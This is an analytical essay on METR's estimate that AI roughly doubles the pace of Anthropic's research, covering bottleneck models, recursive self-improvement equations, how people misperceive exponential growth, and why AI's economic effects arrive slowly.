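Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that explaining what drives the speed-up would hurt Anthropic commercially and give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. The concern is reasonable, particularly for anyone who wants AI to slow down, but the redacted material includes the analysis of bottlenecks,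 which readers most need to judge whether the acceleration will continue.

METR's independence is some reassurance. It takes no payment for such work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, though AI companies give it free use of their models. Its staff had also expected to find a smaller acceleration. METR explains that a large one would be surprising because ideas get harder to find and progress depends heavily on adding computing power. Most of the staff who worked on the project changed their minds after seeing the evidence, although some disagreement remained.

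The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which have clear criteria for success. METR doesn't know how far the acceleration extends to broader and vaguer work, where AI agents also do worst. Anthropic's models could be improving twice as fast at mathematics and programming but hardly any faster at deciding which research is worth doing.

The estimate also depends on the method, the models included, and the baseline. Thomas notes that some of METR's alternative methods give results outside the interval of 1.5 to 2.8. TheZvi reports that the estimate was only about 1.7 before Anthropic's latest internal models were added. METR also thinks Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025, the baseline, may have been unusually slow. If a normal pace would have been 20 points a year instead of 15, 28.5 points is only 1.4 times normal.

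The estimate could also be too low, because some of Anthropic's growth rates have recently risen further and METR says its index has sometimes understated the growth of AI's real-world effects. Overall, METR would not be surprised if the true acceleration were closer to 1.3 or to 3.

### What Anthropic had said before

Anthropic's own estimates had been lower. When it announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it wrote that AI was "well short of" causing a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, because the argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of the research.

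Anthropic's public risk report in August called the speed-up from AI significant but put it below a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true factor above 2 plausible. From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

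The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number. It still matters because Anthropic's safety policy relies on thresholds, and a company has an incentive to report that it is still below one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), released alongside its assessment, METR agrees that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. KSL reports that METR also said the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the assessment and Anthropic's policy and thought the company had passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

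McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He promised a report with Anthropic's analysis of the company's pace and where it stands relative to its policy.

### Surveys and the automation index

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than 1.7. According to The Indian Express, they said that with the company's most capable internal model they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was twice the gain they reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. The figures come from interviews and informal polls on Slack.

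People are bad at estimating how much AI speeds up their work. In an experiment by METR in early 2025, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Anthropic's staff have better models and far more practice, so they are unlikely to be wrong about the direction. But they may be judging by how much more they produce rather than how much faster their research advances. A researcher who makes 12 charts in the time one used to take is 12 times as fast at making charts, but if she needed only two of them, her research has sped up much less.

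An earlier survey suggesting that Mythos had made Anthropic's staff four times as productive had already raised doubts. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked Anthropic to say whether it believed the number and to report its leaders' views on a precisely defined question. It also suggested that an outside group run the surveys. METR's interviews partly met this request, although METR still found the answers hard to interpret. In its May review, METR had criticised Anthropic's staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

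Anthropic's R&D automation index measures the share of the company's research work that AI leads. Anthropic reported in September that Claude led 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude still worked under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work.

Benjamin Todd extrapolated these figures and found that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. If Claude's share instead grew steadily by 25 percentage points every six months, it would reach that second point in early 2028. Neither date is very reliable, because the first 25% of the work may have been the easiest to hand over.

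### The ceiling set by slow work

A high share of automated work does not guarantee a large speed-up. Suppose a share *s* of the work stays at human speed and AI makes the rest *k* times as fast. The whole job then goes

speed-up = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*)

times as fast as before. As *k* grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, so the speed-up can never exceed 1/*s*. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. If a quarter of a project consists of waiting for people to make decisions, the project can go at most four times as fast. With AI doing the other three-quarters 12 times as fast, it goes 3.2 times as fast.

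If the 26% of work that Claude led in August had taken no time, and the other 74% had gone at its old speed, research would have been only 1.35 times as fast. For a speed-up of 1.7, AI must therefore also help people with much of the work they still lead. This fits what Anthropic's staff told METR, that AI acts mainly as an assistant.

The maximum speedup rises slowly at first. It is 2x when AI does half of the work, 10x at 90%, and 100x at 99%. A company could therefore automate most of its research with modest effects, then speed up greatly as it automated the last few tasks. A long ordinary period could end abruptly in this way, if those last tasks can be automated at all.

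### Kwa's analysis of eight times as much code

The formula assumes that every project needs the same mix of work as before, but in practice people do more of whatever has become easier. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) accounted for this in July, four months before METR's report, when he asked what Anthropic's claim that it produces eight times as much code per person implies about its research.

Kwa assumes that AI helps only with coding, and that extra code is of some use even without more of the other work. His starting point is a standard formula from economics:

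*Y* = *C*^*a* × *N*^(1 − *a*)

where *Y* is research output, *C* is the amount of code, *N* is the amount of other work, and *a* is the share of time that researchers used to spend coding. If *a* is one half, *N* stays the same and *C* becomes eight times as large, then *Y* becomes √8, or 2.8, times as large. AI would be as useful as making the researcher 2.8 times as fast at everything.

The answer changes little if code is a poorer substitute for other work. Suppose the researcher now codes 23 times as fast but spends only 17% of her time on it. She still produces about eight times as much code, and she has 83% of her time for other work instead of 50%. Her total output again rises to a little under three times its old level. Because she can adjust how she works, the ceiling on her output in this example is four times its old level, instead of the two times that the simple formula gives.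 Only AI that helps with the other work can raise that ceiling further.

Kwa's result depends on the new code being as useful as the old. Anthropic wrote that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 experiment, ten programmers wrote about 1.8 times as much code when they could use AI, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.6. Dividing 8 by 1.8 to adjust for this, then taking the square root, reduces the researcher's speed-up to about 2.1.

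People also use AI to write code they would never have bothered to write by hand. Tom Cunningham, who commented on Kwa's draft, calls these "Cadillac tasks". Nate Rush, another commenter, thought that if AI is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of its code is nearly worthless, the amount of useful code has grown only about 2.5-fold. By Kwa's formula, that would make a researcher 1.6 times as productive.

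In response to the first objection, Kwa says that code per person rose from 2.5 times its old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026, and then to 8 times. AI was already writing most of the code by the end of 2025, and he doubts that the newer models are much wordier. This answers the concern about wordiness well, but it doesn't show that the extra code was useful. His central estimate, after allowing for such problems, is 2.5. Some of his colleagues disagree. Claude checked the mathematics, but no second person did.

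### From faster researchers to faster research

If a company's researchers work 2.8 times as fast, its research speeds up by less than that, because they still have to share the company's chips. Kwa uses a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt, in which research speed is proportional to the researchers' speed to the power of 0.55, multiplied by their computing power to the power of 0.45. With the same computing power, researchers who work 2.8 times as fast make research about 1.8 times as fast. To double the speed of research, they would have to work about 3.5 times as fast.

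Kwa's estimate of 1.8 is very close to the 1.7 that METR's assessment gives if AI's share is 80%. The agreement is encouraging but not strong evidence, because the two estimates cover different months and both rely on Anthropic's data. They also measure slightly different things. METR's figure includes progress from larger training runs, so the speed-up of research itself must be above 1.7.

If the employees' answers were right and every researcher were 12 times as fast, the same formula suggests that research would go almost four times as fast. The poll covered people with access to Anthropic's best internal model, so the average for the whole company may be lower.

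### Whether computing power for experiments is the limit

Greenblatt's formula sets no limit on how much research can speed up as researchers get faster. A hundredfold increase in their speed would make research almost 13 times as fast, even with no extra chips. Someone who thinks that experiments set a firm limit would reject this. They would argue that researchers can usefully analyse only the experiments they have the chips to run, and that thinking faster helps very little once they have chosen the best ones.

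The research organisation Forethought examined this problem in its work on a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI improves its own methods very quickly without more chips. The two main obstacles it identified were that a fixed amount of computing power limits how many experiments a company can run at once, and that training each new generation of AI could take months.

Forethought thinks better methods could reduce the computing power that experiments need and the time that training runs take. If a company learns to train models with half the computing power, it can run 200 experiments on the chips that used to support 100, or finish a four-month training run in two months. Past improvements have made experiments and training runs more efficient. AI could also pick better experiments, as it does in *AI 2027*.

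Whether this is enough depends on how large the experiments have to be. Researchers can test some ideas cheaply on small models, but an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one. If the important experiments need models nearly as large as the newest one, and new models keep getting larger, those experiments will use up much of the gain in efficiency.

METR's finding is some evidence that limited computing power for experiments will not stop progress within a year, but it could become a bigger constraint as researchers get faster. A company whose researchers are twice as fast may have enough chips to keep them busy, but it would not have enough if they were 20 times as fast.

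### When the loop compounds and when it fades

Even a large speed-up can happen only once. For AI to keep accelerating its own development, each improvement has to add more to research than the next improvement requires. A simple equation makes this condition exact:

*g* = *c* × *E* × *A*^(*λ* − *β*)

Here *A* is the level of a company's AI, *g* is its growth rate, and *c* is the initial value of *g*. *E* is the research effort that comes from people and chips. Both *A* and *E* start at 1. *λ* measures how much improvements in AI help research. Each time *A* doubles, AI multiplies research effort by a further 2^*λ*. *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each time *A* doubles, the same percentage improvement takes 2^*β* times as much effort.

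If the company adds no people or chips, AI improves at a rising percentage rate when *λ* is greater than *β*, a falling rate when *λ* is smaller, and a constant rate when the two are equal. Each doubling of *A* then takes 2^(*β* − *λ*) times as long as the one before, which is the ratio *r* from the first section.

The following numbers are invented to illustrate the difference. In both cases *β* is 0.6 and the first doubling takes a year.

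| Doubling of *A* | *λ* = 0.9 | *λ* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 9.7 months | 14.8 months |
| Third | 7.9 months | 18.2 months |
| Fourth | 6.4 months | 22.4 months |
| Fifth | 5.2 months | 27.6 months |
| All five | 3.4 years | 7.9 years |

AI helps with its own development in both columns, but in the right-hand column it doesn't help enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

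Real companies do add people and chips. If *E* grows at a constant rate *n* and *λ* is smaller than *β*, the growth rate of AI settles at *n*/(*β* − *λ*), compared with *n*/*β* without any help from AI. With the numbers in the right-hand column, that is *n*/0.3 instead of *n*/0.6, or twice as fast. A company could permanently double its pace by using AI without ever entering a runaway loop.

So the doubling that METR found does not by itself show whether Anthropic meets the condition. If AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast, and the pace has already settled, then *λ* is about 42% of *β*. The loop would need to become about 2.4 times as strong before growth accelerated without more people and chips. It would need to become 3.5 times as strong if the speed-up were 1.4, the bottom of METR's interval, and 1.7 times as strong if the speed-up were 2.4, the top.

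This calculation could easily be too reassuring. The pace has probably not settled after only a year, particularly if some growth rates at Anthropic are still rising, as METR reports. The rest of the work keeps *λ* low while AI helps only with code, but *λ* could rise quickly if AI also became good at choosing experiments. It would then fall if researchers became so fast that they ran out of chips. *β* is just as uncertain, since nobody knows how much harder the next ideas will be.

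### A dispute that mostly began before METR's report

Experts had argued about the strength of this loop without much data from inside the companies. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held a workshop on it in July 2025. According to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, some observers saw the use of AI in research as the start of full automation, possibly followed by rapid acceleration. Others saw it as a "mundane extension" of researchers' existing software tools. The participants disagreed about how likely rapid acceleration was, but CSET concluded that automated research could cause major strategic surprise.

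METR's report also came after Forethought's analysis, Kwa's estimate, Anthropic's automation index and the September post in which Naam questioned whether an intelligence explosion was under way. The report should make people who expected almost no speed-up less confident. It is less of a problem for people who accept that AI helps but expect the pace to level off, because they could have predicted a speed-up of 1.7.

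Mowshowitz thinks that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He adds that the estimates could be wrong, a bottleneck could appear, or companies could choose to stop.

The best evidence will come from repeating METR's measurement. If Anthropic's index is still growing at about 1.9 times its old rate at the end of 2027, despite much better models, the loop is probably fading. If it is growing at four times the old rate, without a matching increase in staff or computing power, the loop is probably compounding. Anthropic's six-week training delay and its 14-day wait before using new models will complicate the comparison, because slower growth in the index could reflect the company's restraint.

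## Why rapid progress can go unnoticed

If METR is right that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, people outside the company might expect to notice. Altman describes progress as a curve that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, which could explain why they might not. He is right about how an exponential looks, but it looks that way from every point, so people can't judge from this how far along the curve they are.

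### What an exponential looks like from the middle

A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every *T* years follows the curve *f*(*t*) = 2^(*t*/*T*). Its value *h* years later is

*f*(*t* + *h*) = 2^(*h*/*T*) × *f*(*t*)

For a given interval ahead (*h*), the multiplier is the same at every starting time (*t*), so moving along the curve has the same effect as rescaling the vertical axis.

METR's time horizons make a convenient example. If the horizon keeps growing eightfold each year, three observers standing a year apart will see this:

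| Horizon now | Gain over the past year | Gain over the coming year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 hours | 1.3 hours | 10.5 hours |
| 12 hours | 10.5 hours | 84 hours |
| 96 hours | 84 hours | 672 hours |

All three observers see eight times as much progress ahead as behind. The same 10.5 hours look very large to the first observer, modest to the second, and almost invisible to the third.

An exponential curve has no "knee" where it turns upwards, though people sometimes say that AI has reached one. On a chart that ends in 2026, the line seems to bend at about 2025. On a chart that ends in 2030, the bend moves to about 2029, and 2026 is on the flat part. The steep part can also disappear when progress is measured differently. On Epoch's index, for example, progress since 2024 looks like a straight line.

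Observers can easily mistake growth that is about to level off for exponential growth and expect it to continue. Many technologies follow an S-shaped curve, on which the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. At a tenth of the ceiling, the growth rate is still 90% of what it was at the start. If the starting rate was eightfold a year, the technology would take only 13 months from there to reach half its ceiling.

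Some curves really do become vertical at a finite time, like the earlier series in which each generation of AI took half as long as the last. To tell these three cases apart, people have to measure whether the doubling time is getting longer, staying the same or getting shorter, because the curve ahead can look steep in all three.

### Misjudging growth

People are bad at extending exponential curves even when they have the numbers. In 1975 the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people a pollution index for five successive years, with values of 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148. Each value is about 2.7 times the last, so at that rate the index would reach about 22,000 after five more years. Nine out of ten people guessed less than half of that.

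Their guesses fitted a simple rule. If a series grows by a factor of e^*b* each year, people continue it as if the factor were about e^(*βb*), where *β* is the share of the exponent they take into account. Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, put *β* at about 0.20 when people see numbers and 0.04 when they see a graph. In the pollution example, *b* is 1, so someone with a *β* of 0.20 would expect growth of 22% a year instead of 172%, and would predict about 400. Someone who saw a graph would predict about 180.

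Watching the trend for longer may not help people extrapolate it, because *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978) found that people did no better when they saw more data points. Timmers and Wagenaar also found that people made considerably smaller errors with falling curves than with rising ones. The falling cost of having AI do a fixed task might therefore convey its progress better than a rising score.

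The way growth is described also affects how much people underestimate it. During the first wave of Covid-19, Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, asked 227 Swiss students how many people would have a disease after 30 days if 974 had it at the start. The right answer was about a million. The median answer was 15,000 among students who read that cases grew by 26% a day and 256,000 among those who read that cases doubled every three days, which is the same growth rate. More than 80% of each group thought most of the others had guessed too low, so knowing about the bias was not enough to avoid it.

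Schonger and Sele also asked how many cases the country would avoid if measures lengthened the doubling time from three days to eight. Most students again guessed far too low. The correct answer is about 985,000, which is almost all of the cases. If people think about AI in the same way, they may underestimate both how much will happen without a slowdown and how much a slowdown would change.

People can also overestimate exponential growth, depending on how it is charted. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* reports that 122 volunteers who continued the curves of imaginary epidemics underestimated growth most on ordinary linear charts. On logarithmic charts, where each doubling takes up the same height, readers tend to guess too high, according to *Is my visualization better than yours?*. Charts of AI progress often use logarithmic axes, so people who get their impression of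 AI from them may expect too much.

People can underestimate rapid growth even after it has happened. In March 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast asked Americans to estimate the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days (*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, 2020). People guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. They thought growth was nearly steady when it was accelerating rapidly, and they underestimated the total growth by 45.7%, although the virus was in the news every day.

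People could make the same mistake about AI if they remember the chatbots of 2023 as better than they were. A researcher could test this by showing people unlabelled answers from models of different years and asking which ones resemble what they used in 2023. If most people chose answers from a later model, their memories would be making the progress look smaller than it was.

Underestimating growth helps explain why so many people failed to predict the results of 2026, but it can't by itself explain why the present feels ordinary. Someone who expects 400 and gets 22,000 should be astonished, so something else must make the surprise fade so quickly.

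### Shifting baselines

The best evidence on fading surprise is a study of comments about the weather, *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019). The researchers searched 2.18 billion US Twitter posts from 2014 to 2016 for these comments. For every county and week, they compared the number of comments with the local temperature and with how unusual that week's temperatures had been over the previous 15 years, relative to the 1980s average for the same week.

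During cold parts of the year, people posted more about the weather when it was three degrees colder than this average. The extra posts disappeared once a county had been that cold in the same week for more than five years in a row. People got used to unusual heat even sooner, though that estimate is less precise. They seemed to treat the weather of two to eight years earlier as normal, with the most recent of those years counting most.

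A baseline that moves like this can hide a large change. Suppose a town warms by 0.05 degrees a year, and its people compare each year with the one four years before. Every year will seem 0.2 degrees warmer than normal, even after a century and five degrees of warming. Moore and colleagues applied their estimated baseline to high-emissions climate projections and found that, on average, 26% of years this century would still seem colder than normal.

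People may have stopped commenting on the cold because they had learned to cope with it, or only because they had come to expect it. To find out which, the researchers measured the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. Unusual cold and humid heat still made these posts more negative after five to ten years, so the weather was affecting people as it had before, even though they had stopped remarking on it.

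This is evidence for the earlier objection to Altman, that people can get used to a change without being able to cope with it.

The study covers weather rather than AI, and its timescale is too slow to explain how quickly people get used to AI. If people judged the systems of December 2026 against those of 2022 to 2024, GPT-6 Astra would seem extraordinary next to the first ChatGPT and GPT-4. Either their baseline for AI moves faster than that, or they don't see what the newest systems can do. A faster baseline is plausible because people experience the weather of a given week only once a year, whereas chatbot users get used to AI daily.

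Even with a moving baseline, people should notice some changes. If AI doubles in ability every year and people compare it with what they knew two years before, it will always seem four times as good as normal. If the doubling time fell to six months, it would soon seem sixteen times as good. People should therefore notice an acceleration, unless their baseline also moves faster. Moore and colleagues add that people may find it harder to get used to storms, floods and other acute events than to changes in average temperatures. The attack on Hugging Face was also an acute event, which may be why it alarmed people who had not been alarmed by years of improving benchmark scores.

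### Gradual change and yes-or-no change

People also judge a change differently depending on whether they see it as a rising number or as a series of yes-or-no events. In *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues showed 799 people a graph of winters in an imaginary town between 1939 and 2019. Half saw each winter's average temperature, and the other half saw whether the town's lake had frozen. The researchers matched the graphs in pairs so that the trend was equally strong in both. On average, people who saw the temperatures rated the impact of climate change at 6.6 out of 10, while those who saw the lake rated it at 7.5.

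A second experiment, with 398 people, suggests why. The data contained no sudden shift, but 73% of people who saw the lake graph thought there was one, compared with 56% of those who saw the temperature graph. People who thought they saw a shift rated the impact higher, whichever graph they had seen.

Temperatures vary so much from one winter to the next that a slow rise can pass for ordinary variation. But when a lake that used to freeze almost every winter later almost never does, it seems to have changed at a particular date. Liu and colleagues found that even an ideal statistical reasoner tends to misread the data this way, and the effect also appeared with real temperature and freezing records (*Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025).

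Most measurements of AI resemble the temperature graph. A model's score rises by a few points, which could be chance, and few people outside the field notice. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis by an AI would be more like the first winter the lake doesn't freeze. Steady progress can also have a sudden effect on a person's own work. A programmer who won't trust an agent until it is reliable enough may work the same way for a year while it improves, then hand over most of her coding within a few weeks. Karpathy's reversal at the end of 2025 looks like an example.

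Liu and colleagues' result also suggests that people can make the opposite mistake. Someone who hears about AI only when it passes a famous milestone may miss the steady progress in between and think its abilities jumped suddenly.

### What most people never see

Some progress goes unnoticed because the public can't see it. METR found an acceleration at Anthropic that is clear only when unreleased models are counted, so people could not have noticed it by using chatbots.

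A fixed delay between internal use and release would not hide an acceleration in AI progress for long. If every model reached the public six months late, people would see the same acceleration six months later. The acceleration could stay hidden if the delays kept growing or if companies never released their best models.

Even with the same model, an AI company can do things that its customers can't. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom thezvi quotes, guesses that AI companies run their models with about 10,000 times as much computing power as the public does, though this figure is very rough. For example, OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes problem took 130 billion tokens. Someone using a million tokens a day would need about 350 years to use that many.

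People may notice little change in the models they use because the easiest requests were already going well. Secret models and huge budgets can't explain why those models seem to change so little. METR's curve for success on tasks of different lengths illustrates the effect. Suppose the curve has the slope estimated earlier for Claude Opus 4.6, and a model's horizon grows from 1 hour to 12, roughly what happened between February 2025 and February 2026. Its success rate then rises from 90% to 97% on one-minute tasks, but almost triples, from 12% to 35%, on tasks that take a person a full working week.

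Someone who asks ten short questions a day would see one failure every three days instead of one a day, an improvement that is easy to miss. An engineer with a week-long project would find that the tool had become worth trying. METR's tasks are mostly technical, so the exact percentages don't apply to recipes or holiday plans, but any measure with a maximum will show smaller and smaller gains near the top.

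The largest recent gains have come in programming, cybersecurity and research mathematics, which few people do. Most people can't judge a proof that even specialists have not yet understood. They learn from the news that it matters, as they would with the discovery of a new particle, and their own work stays the same.

### Moving the standard

People also tend to stop calling a task intelligent once a machine can do it. The computer scientist Larry Tesler said that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. Chess was once a standard example of a game that required thought, but after computers mastered it, many people decided that it had only required a lot of calculation. As with the Turing test, each success then leaves one fewer achievement that would seem strange.

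Sometimes people are right to change the standard. Before anyone built a strong chess program, it was reasonable to think that a machine would need something like general intelligence to beat a world champion. The computer Deep Blue beat Kasparov without it, so people were right to stop treating chess as a test of general intelligence.

Changing the test is harder to defend when people do it after every success and never say what would satisfy them. They can avoid this by fixing the test in advance. Chollet's demand that AI do a job from 2022 from beginning to end is fixed in this way, because nobody can later redefine the job to exclude what AI has learned to do. It would be just as useful for people who find AI's mathematics in 2026 unimpressive to write down now which result in 2027 would impress them.

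### Whether concern falls as use grows

Surveys give little sign that Americans' concern about AI is falling as they use it more, as it should if they are adapting to it. In 2021, 37% of adults told the Pew Research Center that the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. The share was 38% in December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out, 52% in August 2023, 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025. Meanwhile, the share who had ever used ChatGPT rose from 18% in mid-2023 to 34% in early 2025.

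Use nearly doubled while concern stayed about the same. This is roughly what we would expect if people had stopped being surprised by AI without becoming comfortable with it, as Moore and colleagues found with the weather. But the surveys can't confirm this, because people who started using ChatGPT may have become less worried while others became more worried, leaving the average unchanged. Concern also depends on the news, and all these surveys came before the Hugging Face attack and the mathematical results of 2026.

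Surveys that followed the same people from year to year could separate these effects. They would need to measure how often AI still surprises people as well as how much it worries them, because someone can stop being surprised by AI and still have good reason to fear it.

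## Why large gains in capability change the economy slowly

Even people who see how capable AI has become may notice little change in their wages, bills or working day. "AI as Normal Technology" attributes this to the decades that companies need to reorganise their work. The history of electric power shows why this takes so long.

### Electric motors in steam-age factories

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow complained that he could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The economic historian Paul David thought this was to be expected. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), he pointed out that people in 1900 could have said the same about dynamos, the machines that generate electricity.

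The light bulb was available by 1879, and New York and London had power stations by 1881, according to History News Network. But in 1899 only 3% of American homes had electric light, and even in towns the share was 8%. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories, according to the newsletter Faster, Please!. They didn't supply more than half until around 1920, when manufacturing productivity also began to rise strongly.

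Narayanan points out that factories gained little from electricity until each machine had its own motor. The buildings were a large part of the reason. A steam-powered factory had several floors stacked around its engine. Separate motors let architects leave out the heavy overhead shafts and design lighter, single-storey factories, according to Buteau, who summarises David's argument on his website.

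Few owners would pull down a sound factory to get these advantages. If a factory lasts 40 years, and owners build the new kind only when the old one wears out, they replace one in 40 each year and need 20 years to replace half. This rough calculation is close to what happened between 1899 and 1920. It also suggests that better motors would not have sped up the change much, since owners were waiting for their old factories to wear out.

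David noticed that the microprocessor was about as old in 1990 as the light bulb had been in 1900. Counting from ChatGPT's release in late 2022, AI in December 2026 is as old as the light bulb was in 1883. But David (1989) had warned in a longer version of the essay that the analogy has many limits if taken literally. Most offices already have the computers and internet connections that AI needs, so companies don't have to wait for buildings to wear out. They still have to decide who checks an AI system's work, who answers for its mistakes and what new staff should learn, and such habits can last as long as a building.

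### Why productivity can seem to fall first

Reorganisation also distorts productivity statistics while it is happening. Productivity is what an economy produces divided by what it uses to produce it. Statisticians can count investment in new machines fairly easily, but they struggle to count investment in better ways of working. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) models what happens when a new technology needs a lot of this uncounted investment.

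Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit a day. It takes ten of them off production to redesign its work around AI. Official output falls from 100 to 90, although the redesign is valuable too. When it is finished, the ten return to production, and each of the 100 workers makes 1.2 units a day. Official productivity rises by a third, from 90 to 120, although the true improvement is a fifth. On a chart, the official figure dips and then climbs past its old level, in the shape of a J.

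Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked for this pattern in earlier computing by adjusting total factor productivity (output relative to labour and capital combined) for hidden investment of this kind. The adjusted figure was 11.3% above the official one at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. Official figures therefore understated productivity growth between those dates by about 0.3 percentage points a year, decades after offices bought their first computers. They found that the effects for AI were still small but growing.

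This theory is convenient for anyone who expects large gains from AI, because it lets them read a disappointing productivity figure as a good sign. It is more convincing when firms can point to work they are doing in the meantime, such as training staff or redesigning processes.

### Wide use and deep use

Many firms now use AI, but few use it heavily. The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they have used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, reports that 23.3% of firms with one to four employees said yes by October 2026, as did 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees, up from about 30% of those larger firms in February.

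These figures are hard to compare over a longer period because the Bureau has changed the question. Until November 2025 it asked only about AI used in producing goods or services, and about 12% of large firms said yes in September 2025. Since 19 October 2026, because of an executive order, it has asked about "Super Intelligence" instead, a term that covers ordinary uses such as a florist having a chatbot write her adverts.

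Other surveys give higher numbers because they ask different people different questions. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI. But the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported that it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm in the past three years. The lack of reported effects is consistent with such light use. If AI lets an executive who works 40 hours a week do in 1.5 hours what used to take three, she gets less than 4% more done.

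Goldman Sachs found a similar gap among 2,473 graduates of its training programme for small businesses, who may be keener on new tools than most owners. In August 2026, 86% of them used AI, up from 56% in 2024, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). About three-quarters of the users had no formal policy for employees' use of it. Only 18% of users had tried AI agents, and 73% used free tools or spent less than $100 a month, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026).

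He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied heavy AI use at a mid-sized software company that let its developers use as much AI as they liked. The company's monthly spending on the coding agent Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Most of the small firms in Goldman's survey spend less on AI for their whole staff than this company spent per developer.

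### From code to customers

Programmers use AI heavily, so software is a good place to see how much of a gain reaches customers. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, because developers who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately.

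Programmers may also try new tools just as they start a busy project, which would make any tool look effective. The researchers therefore ran the same comparison on Docker, a programming tool without AI. Programmers who adopted Docker saved 23% more sets of code changes in the long run, compared with 109% more for those who adopted AI agents that work alongside them.

The table shows the combined effect of three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone.

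| Stage | Output after adoption, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (proposals to add changes to a project) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions ready for users) | 1.3 times |

The steepest fall comes at the start, but some of it may not be a real loss, since AI tends to write more lines of code for the same job. Longer code can't explain why 2.5 times as many pull requests led to only 1.3 times as many releases. Someone still has to review each change, check that it works with everything else and decide when a version is good enough to release.

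App store data suggest that even more of the gain disappears after release. Developers published between 30,000 and 50,000 new iPhone apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. But use of new apps, measured roughly by the total number of ratings each month's releases received in their first three months, stayed about the same. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether this is because many of the extra apps are poor or because people have only so much attention for new ones.

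They explain the losses with a model in which each stage combines material from the stage before with people's own effort. With their estimates, and with everything starting at 1, it can take this form:

*Y* = (0.75 × *X*^(−3) + 0.25 × *H*^(−3))^(−1/3)

Here *Y* is the output of a stage, *X* is the material it receives and *H* is human effort. The exponents come from an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. At an elasticity of zero, more of one input can't make up for any shortage of the other, just as extra car bodies can't make up for missing engines. If *H* stays at 1, doubling *X* raises *Y* to only 1.43, and an unlimited *X* raises it to 1.59.

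Five such steps separate lines of code from releases. By this formula, an AI that wrote unlimited code but helped with nothing else would raise releases by only about 9%. This is the same ceiling on speed-ups described earlier, except that some of the gain is lost at every stage.

Demirer and colleagues fitted the model to autocomplete, which only helps to write code. Agents do better than the model predicts at several later stages, because they can also prepare commits and pull requests. The model is very simplified, but this suggests that more of the gain will reach customers as AI takes over the later stages. Quartz (2026) notes that code written today may ship weeks or months from now, so some of the gain may just be delayed. It also notes that the study leaves out software that companies build for their own use.

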